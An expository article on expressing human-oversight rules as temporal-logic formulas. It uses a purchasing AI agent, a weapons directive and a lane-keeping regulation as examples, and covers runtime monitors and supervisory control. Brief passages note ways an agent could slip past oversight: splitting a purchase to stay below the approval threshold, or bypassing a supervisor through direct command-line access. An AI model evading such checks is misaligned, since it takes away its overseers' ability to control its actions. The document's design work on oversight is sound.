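# Temporal-logic specifications of human oversight

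## Human oversight, traces and the basic temporal operators

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about the order of events, such as "this always holds" or "that does not happen until this has". Philosophers developed early systems, called tense logic, and in the late 1970s computer scientists adopted them to specify what a program should do while it runs. The same languages can specify what people should be able to do about a program. For example, "a human must decide within ten minutes of an autonomous action" is a rule about the order and timing of events. Once someone writes it as a formula, a computer can check a design or a log against it.

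Some rules of this kind come from law, such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The definition does not specify when the person has to act, and the usual terms for this timing are muddled.

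### Approval, supervision and review

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the common spatial terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" causally, by whether the process would produce its output if the human did nothing. If it would not, the human is in the loop and their contribution works as a gate. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. If the process would produce the output anyway, but the human can prevent, change or override it, the human is on the loop and their contribution works as a switch.

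Older scales of automation make this difference easy to miss. On the scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which Baum and Laux discuss, a level-5 computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and a level-6 computer gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The two levels are adjacent, but an absent manager stops every order at level 5 and lets every order through at level 6.

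In this taxonomy, a person who reviews what the system did last week is also on the loop, but asynchronously, because their corrections can affect only later decisions. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed such a case for three months. Eight university tutors read anonymised chats between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and had to comment on at least five conversations a week. Their feedback went into the model only once in that time, and it always came after the student had received the answer. If decisions take effect only after a periodic batch review, however, Baum and Laux class the reviewer with real-time supervisors despite the delay, because the reviewer can still intervene before the decisions take effect. They also recognise an anticipatory mode, in which people set limits before the system acts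 and revise them based on what it does, as when a company sets a spending threshold and adjusts it every quarter.

Baum and Laux also argue that oversight in the legal sense always means being on the loop. Someone who must click "approve" on each decision, and does so by habit, is a component of the process rather than an overseer of it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, instead reserve "control" for operational measures before or during operation and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. They add that a production line with a human quality inspector is either one system with a human inside it or two systems, one checking the other, depending on where the analyst puts the boundary. Baum and Laux concede that their own categories similarly depend on what one counts as the decision process. When writing a formula, the labels matter less than two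 facts that either vocabulary can record: whether the human acts before the action takes effect, and what the system does if the human doesn't respond.

### A purchasing agent

Besanson (2026) proposes *SARC*, an architecture for governing AI agents while they run, and gives a sample specification for an agent that places a company's purchase orders. The agent can create small orders by itself, but the runtime suspends any order of 50,000 euros or more and routes it to the procurement managers. If they don't decide within 600 seconds, the runtime denies the order. The example is invented, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that pause an agent at run time for a human decision.

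Before writing a formula about the agent, one has to describe the scenario as a list of events. Seven events are enough for orders at or above the threshold.

| Event | What happens | Whose event |
|---|---|---|
| `propose` | The agent puts forward an order | System |
| `notify` | The system alerts a manager | System |
| `execute` | The system places the order with the supplier | System |
| `approve` | A manager accepts the order | Human |
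| `deny` | A manager rejects the order | Human |
| `reverse` | The system cancels an order it has already placed | System |
| `tick` | One second passes | Neither (the clock) |

A fallback is what the system does when no human decision arrives in time, such as the runtime's own refusal at 600 seconds. That refusal should have a different name from `deny` so that timeouts in the log aren't mistaken for human decisions.

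Besanson's agent has an approval gate, which requires human approval before an action goes ahead, so a successful order follows the sequence `propose`, `notify`, `approve`, `execute`. A company could instead let the agent buy at once and give the manager ten minutes to object. A rejected order would then follow the sequence `propose`, `execute`, `notify`, `deny`, `reverse`. This works only within a reversibility window, a period in which the company can still undo the purchase without compounding cost.

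In either arrangement, the events leave out a good deal. *Guarded Commits* (2026), on human approval in AI workflows, observes that when a separate system handles the approval, the workflow's log may preserve the outcome without the evidence the reviewer saw. An `approve` event means that a manager approved, but it doesn't record what the manager read beforehand, so no formula over these seven events can refer to that.

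### Traces and operators

A trace is the sequence of events or states that one run of a system produces. Pnueli is credited with bringing temporal logic to such sequences in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Classical accounts of correctness dealt with programs that start, compute and stop with the right result, so they were little help with operating systems, which normally keep running. Pnueli described a system by its states, its initial state and a relation that determines which states may follow each state. Every execution is a sequence of states, and he adapted an existing tense logic to express properties of these sequences. His paper has two temporal operators, F and G. Linear temporal logic (LTL), as used today, also has "next" and "until".

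LTL formulas apply to infinite traces because these systems have no planned end. Each trace in the table below concerns a single order and has one event per position. The dots stand for ticks that go on forever, and ¬ means "not".

| Formula | Reading | Holds on | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `G ¬reverse` | Always: the system never reverses the order | `propose, approve, execute, …` | `propose, execute, notify, deny, reverse, …` |
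| `F approve` | Eventually: a manager approves at some point | `propose, tick, approve, execute, …` | `propose, notify, …` |
| `X notify` | Next: the very next event is a notification | `propose, notify, approve, …` | `propose, tick, notify, …` |
| `(¬execute) U approve` | Until: no execution before an approval, and an approval does come | `propose, approve, execute, …` | `propose, notify, …` |
| `(¬execute) W approve` | Weak until: no execution before an approval, whether or not one comes | `propose, notify, …` | `propose, execute, notify, approve, …` |

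Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the exact conditions for X and U. Here t|i is what remains of a trace t after its first i positions. X φ holds on t if φ holds on t|1, and φ U ψ holds on t if, for some i, ψ holds on t|i and φ holds on t|j for every j smaller than i. The remaining operators are abbreviations. F φ means "true U φ", and G φ means ¬F ¬φ. Weak until allows for the case in which the awaited event never happens. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* defines φ W ψ as (G φ) or (φ U ψ).

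The choice between U and W matters for human oversight when nobody ever looks at an order. The trace is then `propose`, `notify` and endless ticks. The system has bought nothing without approval, so the gate has worked and the formula with W holds. The formula with U fails because U also requires an approval to occur, and only a manager can give one.

Operators can be nested, as in `G(propose → F(approve ∨ deny))`, which means that whenever the agent proposes an order, a manager eventually approves or denies it. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, call this the response pattern and describe it as very common. The formula sets no deadline, so a manager who answers after a year still satisfies it. Pnueli raised the question of whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds, but set it aside. Metric temporal logic, a later extension,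 adds time limits to the operators, so the formula can include the ten-minute limit.

LTL also cannot express a person's power to intervene. An LTL formula applies to one trace at a time, and a system satisfies the formula if all of its traces do. LTL can therefore express an approval gate, which requires that execution never precede approval on any trace. The power to intervene, however, concerns something that could happen, even if it never does. Sogokon and colleagues give the similar example of a robot for which it must always be possible to reach a certain place. LTL cannot express that requirement, but computation tree logic can, because it quantifies over the different paths that lead on from a state. "A manager can always still deny the order" has the same form. LTL can require that a reversal follow every denial, `G(deny → F reverse)`, but not that anyone ever be able to deny the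 order.

### Verification, synthesis and monitoring

Verification takes a model of the system and checks that every trace the model allows satisfies the formula. A program can do this automatically for a model with finitely many states, and Pnueli's procedure for `G(p → F q)` is short enough to follow by hand. It treats the model as a graph of states and deletes every state in which q holds. If an endless path still leads on from some state in which p holds, q never follows p on that path, and the formula fails. In the purchasing model, p is a proposed order and q a decision. The waiting state has a tick that leads back to itself, so there is an endless path on which the manager never answers. Pnueli, however, counted only fair paths, on which no processor waits forever for its turn. Treating the manager as another processor, whose only possible step is a decision, excludes the endless wait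 and makes the formula true. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the manager answers. Sogokon and colleagues make a similar point about a project that checked the control system of an unmanned aircraft against three passages from the Rules of the Air, a document of some 15,000 words. The result is meaningful only if the formulas match the intended meaning of the rules and the model matches the aircraft.

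Synthesis builds a controller from the formula. *TempoBench* (2025) traces the problem to Church in 1963 and its LTL version to Pnueli and Rosner in 1989. Computer scientists usually present it as a game. In each round the environment chooses its events, then the system chooses its own, and the system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the formula. In a small example from *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026), the environment may send a request at any step, and the system must issue a grant at the next step and at no other time. The system can win by remembering only whether a request came in the previous step. A formula is realizable if some strategy wins whatever the environment does. For a realizable formula, the paper's tool outputs such a strategy as a finite state machine or a circuit. For an unrealizable one, it can output the strategy by which the environment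 wins. In the worst case the computation takes doubly exponential time. The procurement manager is part of the environment in this game and is allowed not to respond.

Monitoring does not require a model. A program reads the events of a live run and reports what they already establish about the formula. Because the run so far is a finite piece of an infinite trace, the verdict is true if every continuation satisfies the formula, false if every continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise. Amjad and colleagues define these three verdicts exactly. For `(¬execute) W approve`, the verdict is undecided after `propose, notify` and becomes permanently true if `approve` comes next or permanently false if `execute` does. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes how to turn an LTL formula into a finite state machine that outputs these verdicts. *MENTOR* (2026) checks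 LTL formulas about the order of an AI agent's tool calls and also blocks the calls that would violate them. A monitor can never reach a verdict on the response pattern without a deadline, because a late decision can always still arrive and a later order can always go unanswered. This is a practical reason, apart from any regulation, to include a numerical deadline in the rule.

For the purchasing agent the number is 600 seconds, and the rule raises three questions. The first is which formula, with which time limit, matches the English sentence. The second is how to design the system so that the formula holds, given that the system cannot make a manager answer. The company will need some combination of early warning, staffing and fallback behaviour. The third is whether a company has its agent under control if every trace satisfies the formula. A manager who approves each order within five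 seconds without reading it always meets the deadline. Cases like this are why people speak of "meaningful" human control, a contested standard that requires more of the human than being present.

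## Writing a deadline for a human decision as a formula

Writing "a human must decide within ten minutes of an autonomous action" as a formula requires defining the action, the decision and when the clock starts. For the purchasing agent, a manager can decide by approving or denying a purchase, so `decide` can stand for `approve ∨ deny`. The action, `act`, is `propose` if the agent waits for approval, or `execute` if it buys first and lets the manager object. If the clock starts at `propose` and the alert takes 90 seconds to reach a manager, the manager has 510 seconds left to decide.

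The formula then grows from the inside out. Adding the limit to `F decide` gives `F≤600 decide`, a decision within 600 seconds of the current position. Making it conditional gives `act → F≤600 decide`, which is automatically true at any position without an action. That formula still concerns only the first position of the trace, so a trace that opens with a tick satisfies it whatever the agent does later. Putting G in front extends it to every position:

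`G(act → F≤600 decide)`

Writing "and" instead of the arrow in `G(act → F≤600 decide)` is an easy mistake with a large effect, because `G(act ∧ F≤600 decide)` requires the agent to act at every moment.

Lepri, Ölveczky and Ábrahám (2010), in *Model Checking Classes of Metric LTL Properties of Object-Oriented Real-Time Maude Specifications*, call this pattern bounded response. One of their examples is a hospital ventilator that, whenever it is off, must be on again within five seconds. A deadline for a manager's decision has the same form, but an engineer can't build a manager to meet it, as they can a ventilator.

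### Safety and liveness

Without a numeric deadline, no finite log can refute the rule, because the decision could still arrive later. This makes `G(act → F decide)` a liveness property, meaning that every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. A trace that violates a safety property, by contrast, does so at some finite point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "Safety" is a technical term here, so a rule that the agent must never buy green paper is also a safety property. Lamport introduced both terms in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider proved in *Defining Liveness* (1985) that every property of traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

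The bounded formula is a safety property: once it is violated, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. With a limit of three seconds, an action in second 0 with no decision in seconds 0 to 3 violates the formula, even if a decision comes in second 4.

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Online Motion Planning with Soft Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, classify timed formulas by the verdicts possible while a run is in progress. An "eventually" with a finite limit can be satisfied, violated or still uncertain. Without a limit, an "eventually" can never be found violated, and an "always" can never be found satisfied. The ten-minute rule therefore gets a definite answer within ten minutes for a single order. Applied to the agent as a whole, the rule is an "always" without a limit, so a log can show that the company broke it but not that the company will always keep it.

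This classification assumes that time keeps advancing. Lepri and colleagues call a path time-divergent if the elapsed time eventually exceeds every bound, but a model can also contain paths on which it doesn't. Suppose a model of the purchasing system deadlocks 599 seconds after an order, and the tool represents the deadlock as an endless series of steps that take no time. The manager never decides, so the formula fails on that path. But the deadline never arrives, so no finite part of the path refutes the formula. A tool that looks only for missed deadlines will overlook this failure, which can occur in a model even though real time doesn't stop.

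### From counting steps to metric temporal logic

LTL has no clock, though it can count steps with X. In the traces used so far, each position holds one event, so a notification uses up a position just as a tick does. To count seconds, one has to redraw the trace so that each position stands for one second and holds the set of events in that second, which may be empty. A limit of three seconds then looks like this:

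`G(act → (decide ∨ X(decide ∨ X(decide ∨ X decide))))`

The manager decides in the same second, or else in the next, and so on for ten minutes, which takes 600 nested X operators. Listing the alternatives separately, as `decide ∨ X decide ∨ XX decide` and so on, would take 180,300. If the company's log records milliseconds, the nested version needs 600,000. The formula is still correct, but it is too long for anyone to proofread.

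The redrawn trace also loses the order of events within a second, which affects the approval gate, `(¬execute) W approve`. If `approve` and `execute` fall in the same second, the result depends on the definition of "until". Lepri and colleagues require the left-hand condition to hold only before the right-hand event, so the gate formula holds even if `execute` actually came first. Li and colleagues require the condition to hold at the moment of the right-hand event too, so the formula fails even if `approve` actually came first. Anyone who writes a gate for a one-second log needs to know which definition the tool uses, or needs a finer log.

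Koymans introduced the compact notation, metric temporal logic (MTL), in *Specifying Real-Time Properties with Metric Temporal Logic* (1990). As Lepri and colleagues define it, `p U[a,b] q` holds on a timed path if q holds at some position, p holds at every position before it, and the total duration of the steps up to that position is at least a and at most b. `F≤k q` abbreviates `true U[0,k] q`, and `G≤k q` means that q never fails within the next k time units. Changing a deadline from ten minutes to fifteen then means changing one number in the formula.

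A computer can check the MTL formula without unfolding it. Lepri and colleagues add a single clock to the model, which measures the time since the earliest unanswered request and returns to zero when a response comes. The computer then only has to check, in ordinary LTL, that every request eventually gets a response and that the clock always stays within the limit. The "eventually" condition catches paths on which time stops. The clock runs only while a request is waiting, so a model with finitely many states still has finitely many once the clock is added, and the check terminates.

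*Modeling and Analyzing Adaptive User-Centric Systems in Real-Time Maude* (Wirsing, Bauer and Schroeder, 2010) extends the method to two more patterns in a model of an advertising screen that reacts to passers-by. One allows several responses with different time limits, as in `G(¬act ∨ F≤600 decide ∨ F≤601 timeout)`, where `timeout` is a refusal issued by the runtime. The other, `G(p ∨ G<b q)`, requires a condition to hold for a minimum time. The model needed minimum times because a screen that rearranged itself instantly could flicker between two layouts. UN Regulation No. 157, discussed below, contains a minimum-time clause.

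### Discrete time, dense time and decidability

MTL leaves open what the time stamps are. In discrete time they are whole numbers, such as seconds. In dense time they are real numbers (or fractions), so there is always another moment between any two. The choice can change a verdict. Suppose the agent proposes an order at 0.4 seconds and the manager answers at 600.9. The gap is 600.5 seconds, so the answer is late. A log that rounds down to whole seconds shows 0 and 600, so the answer counts as on time. Rounding down never makes a punctual answer late, so any error favours the company, by less than a second. An error that small hardly matters for purchase orders, but it can matter for a vehicle.

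The choice between discrete and dense time also affects whether a program can check a formula for contradictions. This check matters because a rule that no trace can satisfy is useless. A program can always do it in discrete time, but Alur and Henzinger proved in *Real-Time Logics* (1993) that no program can do it for every MTL formula in dense time.

When formulas can require events at exact times, no general procedure can decide whether a formula has a satisfying trace. Any number of events fits into one second of dense time, so one second of a trace can hold the entire memory of a computer, written as a row of events. A formula such as `G(a → F=1 a)` requires every event `a` to recur exactly one second later. Enough formulas of this type can force the next second to hold the memory after one step of a program, with every symbol copied to the same position except where the program changes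 it. If the memory grows, the events crowd closer together. Whether the combined formula has a satisfying trace then depends on the program's long-run behavior, which is undecidable in general.

"Within ten minutes" avoids the problem because the decision may come anywhere in an interval, so the formula can't fix the exact time of each event or force exact copies. Alur, Feder and Henzinger used this observation to build metric interval temporal logic (MITL) in *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (1996). MITL is MTL without single-point intervals. In Li and colleagues' syntax, the upper end of every interval must be larger than the lower end. A program can convert any MITL formula into a timed automaton, which is a finite state machine with a finite number of clocks.

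The table shows how hard it is to decide whether some trace satisfies a formula. Roughly, PSPACE-complete means that the memory needed grows polynomially with the length of the formula, and EXPSPACE-complete means that it can grow exponentially. A time limit adds only its number of digits to that length, so a short formula with a large time limit can require a lot of memory.

| Logic | Time | Cost |
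|---|---|---|
| LTL | Steps only | PSPACE-complete |
| MTL | Discrete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| MTL | Dense, infinite traces | Undecidable |
| MITL | Dense | EXPSPACE-complete |
| MITL with only one-sided limits, such as ≤k or ≥k | Dense | PSPACE-complete |

`G(act → F≤600 decide)` belongs in the last row, so in this respect the deadline is no harder to handle than plain LTL. There is also an exception to the undecidability, which Ouaknine and Worrell proved in *On the Decidability of Metric Temporal Logic* (2005): the question becomes decidable for finite traces if the formula is evaluated only when an event happens. Their procedure's worst-case running time is so large that the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

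A company can write an exact time into an oversight rule without noticing. To make the runtime refuse an order "at 600 seconds", it might write `G(act → (F≤600 decide ∨ F=600 timeout))`, but MITL excludes exact-time constraints like `F=600`. Since real timers don't fire at an exact instant anyway, the company can replace that part with `F[600,601] timeout`, which MITL permits and which allows the refusal to come between 600 and 601 seconds.

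### Drafting errors on short traces

A formula can be well formed and decidable and still express the wrong rule. Short traces are the quickest way to see this because readers can check them by hand. The traces below use the formula `G(act → F≤3 decide)`, which sets a limit of three seconds. Nothing happens after the last event listed.

| Trace | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Second 0: the agent proposes order A. Second 1: it proposes order B. Second 2: a manager approves A. | Holds | Nobody decided on B |
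| Second 0: the agent places an order, but the log lacks the label "autonomous". | Holds | Nobody decided at all |
| Second 0: the agent proposes an order. Second 1: a manager dismisses the alert, and the system logs `decide`. | Holds | Nobody considered the order |
| Second 0: a manager approves an order. Second 1: the agent places it, and the formula treats `execute` as `act`. | Fails | The manager decided beforehand |

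In the trace with two orders, the approval of A comes two seconds after A and one second after B, so it satisfies the formula for both, because the formula doesn't distinguish whose approval it is. The single clock of Lepri and colleagues works for the same reason, since any response clears everything that is waiting. This is right for a ventilator, where switching it on once ends every earlier pause, but wrong for purchase orders. The fix is to give each order an identifier i and require `G(act_i → F≤3 decide_i)` for every i. The trace then fails at the end of second 4, when the time for B runs out. Each open order now needs its own clock. If the agent can propose an order every second and the limit is 600 seconds, 601 orders can be open at once.

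A company could instead keep the simple formula and space out the orders. Lepri and colleagues also cover this pattern, which they call minimum separation. The formula `G(p → (p W G≤r ¬p))` requires a gap of at least r between one occurrence of p and the next. If the agent must wait more than ten minutes between proposals, a timely decision on one order arrives before the next order exists, so it can't count for both. But this limits the agent to about six large orders an hour, and identifiers are easy to add.

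The unlabelled order is an example of vacuity. If `act` is short for `execute ∧ autonomous` and the software never sets the `autonomous` label, `act` is false at every position, and the formula holds without requiring anything of anybody. The same thing happens if the agent splits a purchase of 80,000 euros into two of 40,000, because neither reaches the threshold. A passing result doesn't reveal the problem. *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, 1997) reports that in hardware verification at IBM, typically 20 percent of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem. A simple test is to replace the required response with something impossible, which reduces the formula to `G ¬act`. If the model still satisfies the formula, the triggering action never occurs in the model.

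Reversing the label is even safer. If the formula applies to every purchase except those marked as started by a human, a missing label causes a false alarm, which somebody will notice.

The dismissed alert counts as a decision because someone defined closing a window as a `decide` event, and temporal logic can't correct that definition. Restricting the event to an explicit approval or refusal helps, but a manager can click "approve" as thoughtlessly as "dismiss". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" would exercise little or no judgment. A formula can exclude the fastest clicks by setting a lower time limit, as in `F[30,600] decide`, but a manager can satisfy it by waiting half a minute and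 then clicking.

The trace fails even though the manager did everything right, because F covers only the present and future, so an approval given before the purchase doesn't count as a response to it. The formula would suit a company that reviews purchases after making them, but this company reviews them beforehand.

### The approval gate and the decision after the fact

Even with the right trigger, a deadline for the decision doesn't stop the agent from buying before the manager decides. If the agent proposes an order, places it a second later and gets an approval a second after that, `G(propose_i → F≤600 decide_i)` still holds. To make the agent wait for approval, the company also needs the gate `(¬execute_i) W approve_i` as a separate formula for each order. Because the gate has no time limit, it still holds if a manager answers late and the agent waits. The deadline formula fails in that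 case, so the company has broken its own rule on response times but hasn't bought anything without permission.

If the agent buys before the manager decides, the manager can only approve the purchase afterward or have it reversed. The company would write `G(execute_i → F≤600 decide_i)` and add `G(deny_i → F≤m reverse_i)`, where m is the time allowed for the cancellation. The decision and the reversal together have to fit into the reversibility window. If the supplier accepts free cancellations for 15 minutes, a decision that takes the full ten minutes leaves 300 seconds to cancel, so m can't exceed 300. A missed deadline is also more serious in this arrangement, because the purchase stands unless someone objects.

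The gate formula also has gaps. Weak until stops applying at the first approval, so the formula still holds if a manager approves an order and then denies it, and the agent places it anyway. Adding `G(deny_i → G ¬execute_i)` closes this gap. An approval also never expires, so the agent could use it a year later at a different price. `G(approve_i → G>3600 ¬execute_i)` forbids a purchase more than an hour after the approval. The identifier must cover the order's content as well as its number. Otherwise the agent could get approval for an order of 50,000 euros and then raise the quantity.

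### Patterns and structured English

Most people who need such rules won't write them from scratch, and probably shouldn't. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) collected 555 specifications from practice and found that 92 percent matched one of a small number of patterns. The *Property Pattern Mappings* cited earlier come from that project. Its catalogue includes the response pattern and a precedence pattern, which covers the approval gate. Each pattern comes with a choice of scopes, such as "globally" or "between Q and R", and a formula for each. People who improvise formulas tend to get the scope wrong, but a company that wants the rule to apply only during office hours can look up the right formula.

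Those patterns had no time limits. Konrad and Cheng added time limits in *Real-Time Specification Patterns* (2005). The paper translates the patterns into MTL and other timed logics, and provides a restricted English grammar for them. The grammar expresses bounded response as "if P holds, then S holds after at most c time units".

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) similarly lets the user write a requirement in restricted English, with fields for scope, condition, component, timing and response. It then produces the formula, a diagram and a simulator for trying out traces. For the purchasing agent, a user might write "upon propose the runtime shall within 600 seconds satisfy decided". The component field is mandatory, so the requirement must name what is responsible for meeting it, which the formula alone does not include. Here the runtime is made responsible for a decision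 that only a manager can make.

Tools of this kind prevent a misplaced G or a wrong arrow, but they don't ensure that the formula requires two decisions for two orders. FRET can introduce another error because it normally treats a condition as triggered when it changes from false to true. If the agent proposes orders in two consecutive seconds, `propose` stays true throughout, so the second order triggers nothing.

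### Directive 3000.09

Official rules are harder to translate into formulas than invented ones, because their drafters did not have events in mind. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapon systems to complete an engagement, in which they select and attack targets, within a timeframe and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If they can't, they must end it or "obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The version of 25 January 2023 is still current. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, has entries as recent as June 2026 and shows no later change to the directive.

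Let T be the timeframe, `limit` the moment at which the system can no longer complete the engagement as intended, and `engage` any further step of the attack. A reasonable translation has two parts:

`G(start → F≤T (complete ∨ terminate ∨ limit))`

`G(limit → ((¬engage) U (terminate ∨ input)))`

The time limit thus applies to the weapon, and the operator has no deadline. After the limit comes an approval gate, which uses the strong "until". In the purchasing example, the strong "until" required something that only a manager could supply. It causes no problem here because the weapon can always terminate the engagement by itself.

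What the clause permits depends on which event the formula uses. The Department of Defense's 2012 version used "seek" where the current one uses "obtain". The system can seek input by itself, as with `notify`, but obtaining input requires an event on the human side. Read literally, the older clause allowed a weapon to send a request and resume the attack without waiting for the answer, and a model checker would have accepted that weapon. The drafters presumably didn't intend this reading, and Firlej and Taeihagh took even the older wording as a classic case of direct human control, in a directive otherwise mostly about control through design.

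The formula does not capture everything in the directive. The directive gives no value for T, which depends on what a commander intends in a particular operation, so someone has to choose a number before the formula can be checked. The event `limit` also depends on a judgment. A system may be "unable" to complete an engagement as intended long before the time is up, for instance because the target has moved towards a village, and the formula presupposes that the system recognises this. Any keystroke could count as `input`. The largest loss is in the sentence that introduces the clause. Under the 2012 text, testing and training "will ensure" that systems behave in this way, and under the current text these measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The formula has no counterpart to sufficient confidence. A single trace that violates it makes it false of the system, whereas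 a reviewer applying the directive could know of such a trace and still approve the weapon.

### The transition demand in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h, and it has the numbers that the directive lacks. When the car reaches a situation that it can't handle, it issues a transition demand, asking the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop. The regulation mentions ten seconds, but it would be hasty to translate the rule as `G(demand → F≤10 takeover)`, with the driver in the place of the procurement manager.

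That is a mistranslation. The manoeuvre is to start "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand", so the ten seconds are a minimum wait for the car. A driver who takes over after twelve seconds, before the car has started to stop, has broken no rule, and the driver may still take over during the manoeuvre itself. There is one exception to the wait. If the car or its lane-keeping system has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin at once. With `severe` for such a failure, the wait becomes

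`G(demand → G<10 (¬manoeuvre ∨ severe))`

which is the minimum-time pattern of Wirsing and colleagues. The obligation to stop if the driver doesn't respond is separate:

`G(demand → F(takeover ∨ manoeuvre))`

This formula has no upper limit because the clause doesn't give one. A car that continued its demand for a minute would not violate it. For events known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, another clause sets a limit based on the road. The car must issue the demand early enough to reach a standstill before the event if the driver never responds: `G(demand → ((¬exit) W (takeover ∨ standstill)))`. The only upper limit in seconds in these clauses applies to the car, which must make its warning more insistent within four seconds: `G(demand → F≤4 (escalate ∨ takeover ∨ manoeuvre))`.

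The regulation defines the human response much more carefully than most oversight rules do. A driver can end a demand by deliberately switching the system off, by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, by checking whether the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or whether the driver's head movements are mainly directed towards the driving task. A `takeover` event defined this way excludes the equivalent of the dismissed alert, although a driver can look at the road without having understood why the car issued the demand.

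Other parts of the text are hard to translate into formulas. The demand must leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but whether ten seconds is sufficient can't be determined from the formulas, because it depends on how quickly people return to driving. The car must stop in the place that minimises risk as far as the circumstances allow, which means comparing that place with all the others where it could have stopped. A limit on braking, normally 4 m/s², can be expressed in a logic with numerical signals but not in one with only events.

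These clauses come from the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks the regulation, lists four later supplements on matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. Its summaries mention no change to the transition demand. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would remove lane-keeping systems approved under those rules from the scope of Regulation No. 157.

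None of these formulas requires the driver to respond. Even if the driver is unconscious, the car can satisfy them by waiting, warning, or slowing down and stopping. But once `act` holds, the purchasing agent can't satisfy `G(act → F≤600 decide)` by itself, because the formula requires a human decision.

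## Designing for a human decision the system cannot command

Whether the purchasing agent can always satisfy `G(act → F≤600 decide)` depends on which events the software can prevent and which it can cause. It can prevent `act` by withholding the order, but it can neither prevent nor cause `decide`. Supervisory control theory, a branch of control engineering, starts from this division of events. Under this theory, a system that must keep the ten-minute rule however the manager behaves must never act.

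### Plants, supervisors and uncontrollable events

In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham survey a theory they began for systems that change state through abrupt events at irregular times, such as factories and communication networks. They model the uncontrolled system, called the plant, as a graph of states. The plant starts in an initial state and moves spontaneously along the graph's arrows, producing an event with each move. One example is a machine that is idle, working or down. The designer marks the states in which a task is complete, such as "idle". A plant is nonblocking if every run can continue to a marked state.

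A supervisor observes events and disables some of those that could come next, and the plant determines which of the remaining events occurs. The supervisor can disable only controllable events. For example, it can keep a machine from starting but can't keep a running machine from breaking down. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies the theory to agents built on language models. It classes the agent's own tool calls as controllable, and human decisions, tool results and incidents as uncontrollable. The tool calls are controllable only if the agent can't bypass the supervisor. An agent that can reach the supplier directly from a command line can place an order the supervisor has disabled, so Gu and Zhu leave the necessary credentials with a trusted broker.

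The designer also specifies a set K of acceptable completed runs. A nonblocking supervisor can confine the plant to exactly K if K is nonempty and controllable, and only then. K is controllable if it meets this condition:

`for all s ∈ K̄ and u ∈ Σu: if su ∈ L(G), then su ∈ K̄`

Here L(G) is the set of finite runs that the plant can produce, and Σu is the set of uncontrollable events. K̄ contains the runs in K and all their beginnings, and su is the run s followed by the event u. In words, if a run has been acceptable so far, no uncontrollable event may make it unacceptable.

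If K fails the condition, the designer can fall back on a smaller set that passes, and there is always a single largest one. The union of two controllable sets is also controllable, because any run in the union belongs to one of the two sets, and that set already contains every uncontrollable continuation of the run. The union of all the controllable subsets of K is therefore the largest behaviour that a supervisor can permit within the specification. This set may contain nothing useful, and may even be empty, because the empty set counts as controllable.

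For a plant with finitely many states, a program finds the answer by working backwards. It starts with every state that isn't forbidden and removes those from which an uncontrollable event leads out of the remaining set. Removing a state can mean that uncontrollable events from other states now lead out of the set, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. It also removes states from which no marked state can be reached any more. The supervisor then disables every controllable event that would lead out of the set.

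### Ticks and forcible events

This version of the theory deals only with the order of events. Brandin and Wonham (1994), in *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems*, added a global clock whose `tick` is an event. Every other event has a lower and an upper time bound, counted in ticks. Once an event becomes possible, it must occur by its upper bound if that bound is finite; otherwise it may never occur. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2013) restate the framework in detail in *Supervision Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems*.

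No supervisor can stop the clock indefinitely, but it can make certain events, called forcible events, happen before the next tick. Forcing is separate from disabling. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) gives the example of landing a plane, which a controller can force within, say, 15 minutes but can't prevent, because the plane has to come down eventually.

The controllability condition now has two cases. Let `Elig_G(s)` be the set of events that the plant can produce after the run s, and `Elig_K(s)` the set of events that the specification allows there. K is controllable if, for every s in K̄,

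`Elig_K(s) ⊇ Elig_G(s) ∩ (Σu ∪ {tick})` when `Elig_K(s)` contains no forcible event, and

`Elig_K(s) ⊇ Elig_G(s) ∩ Σu` when it contains at least one.

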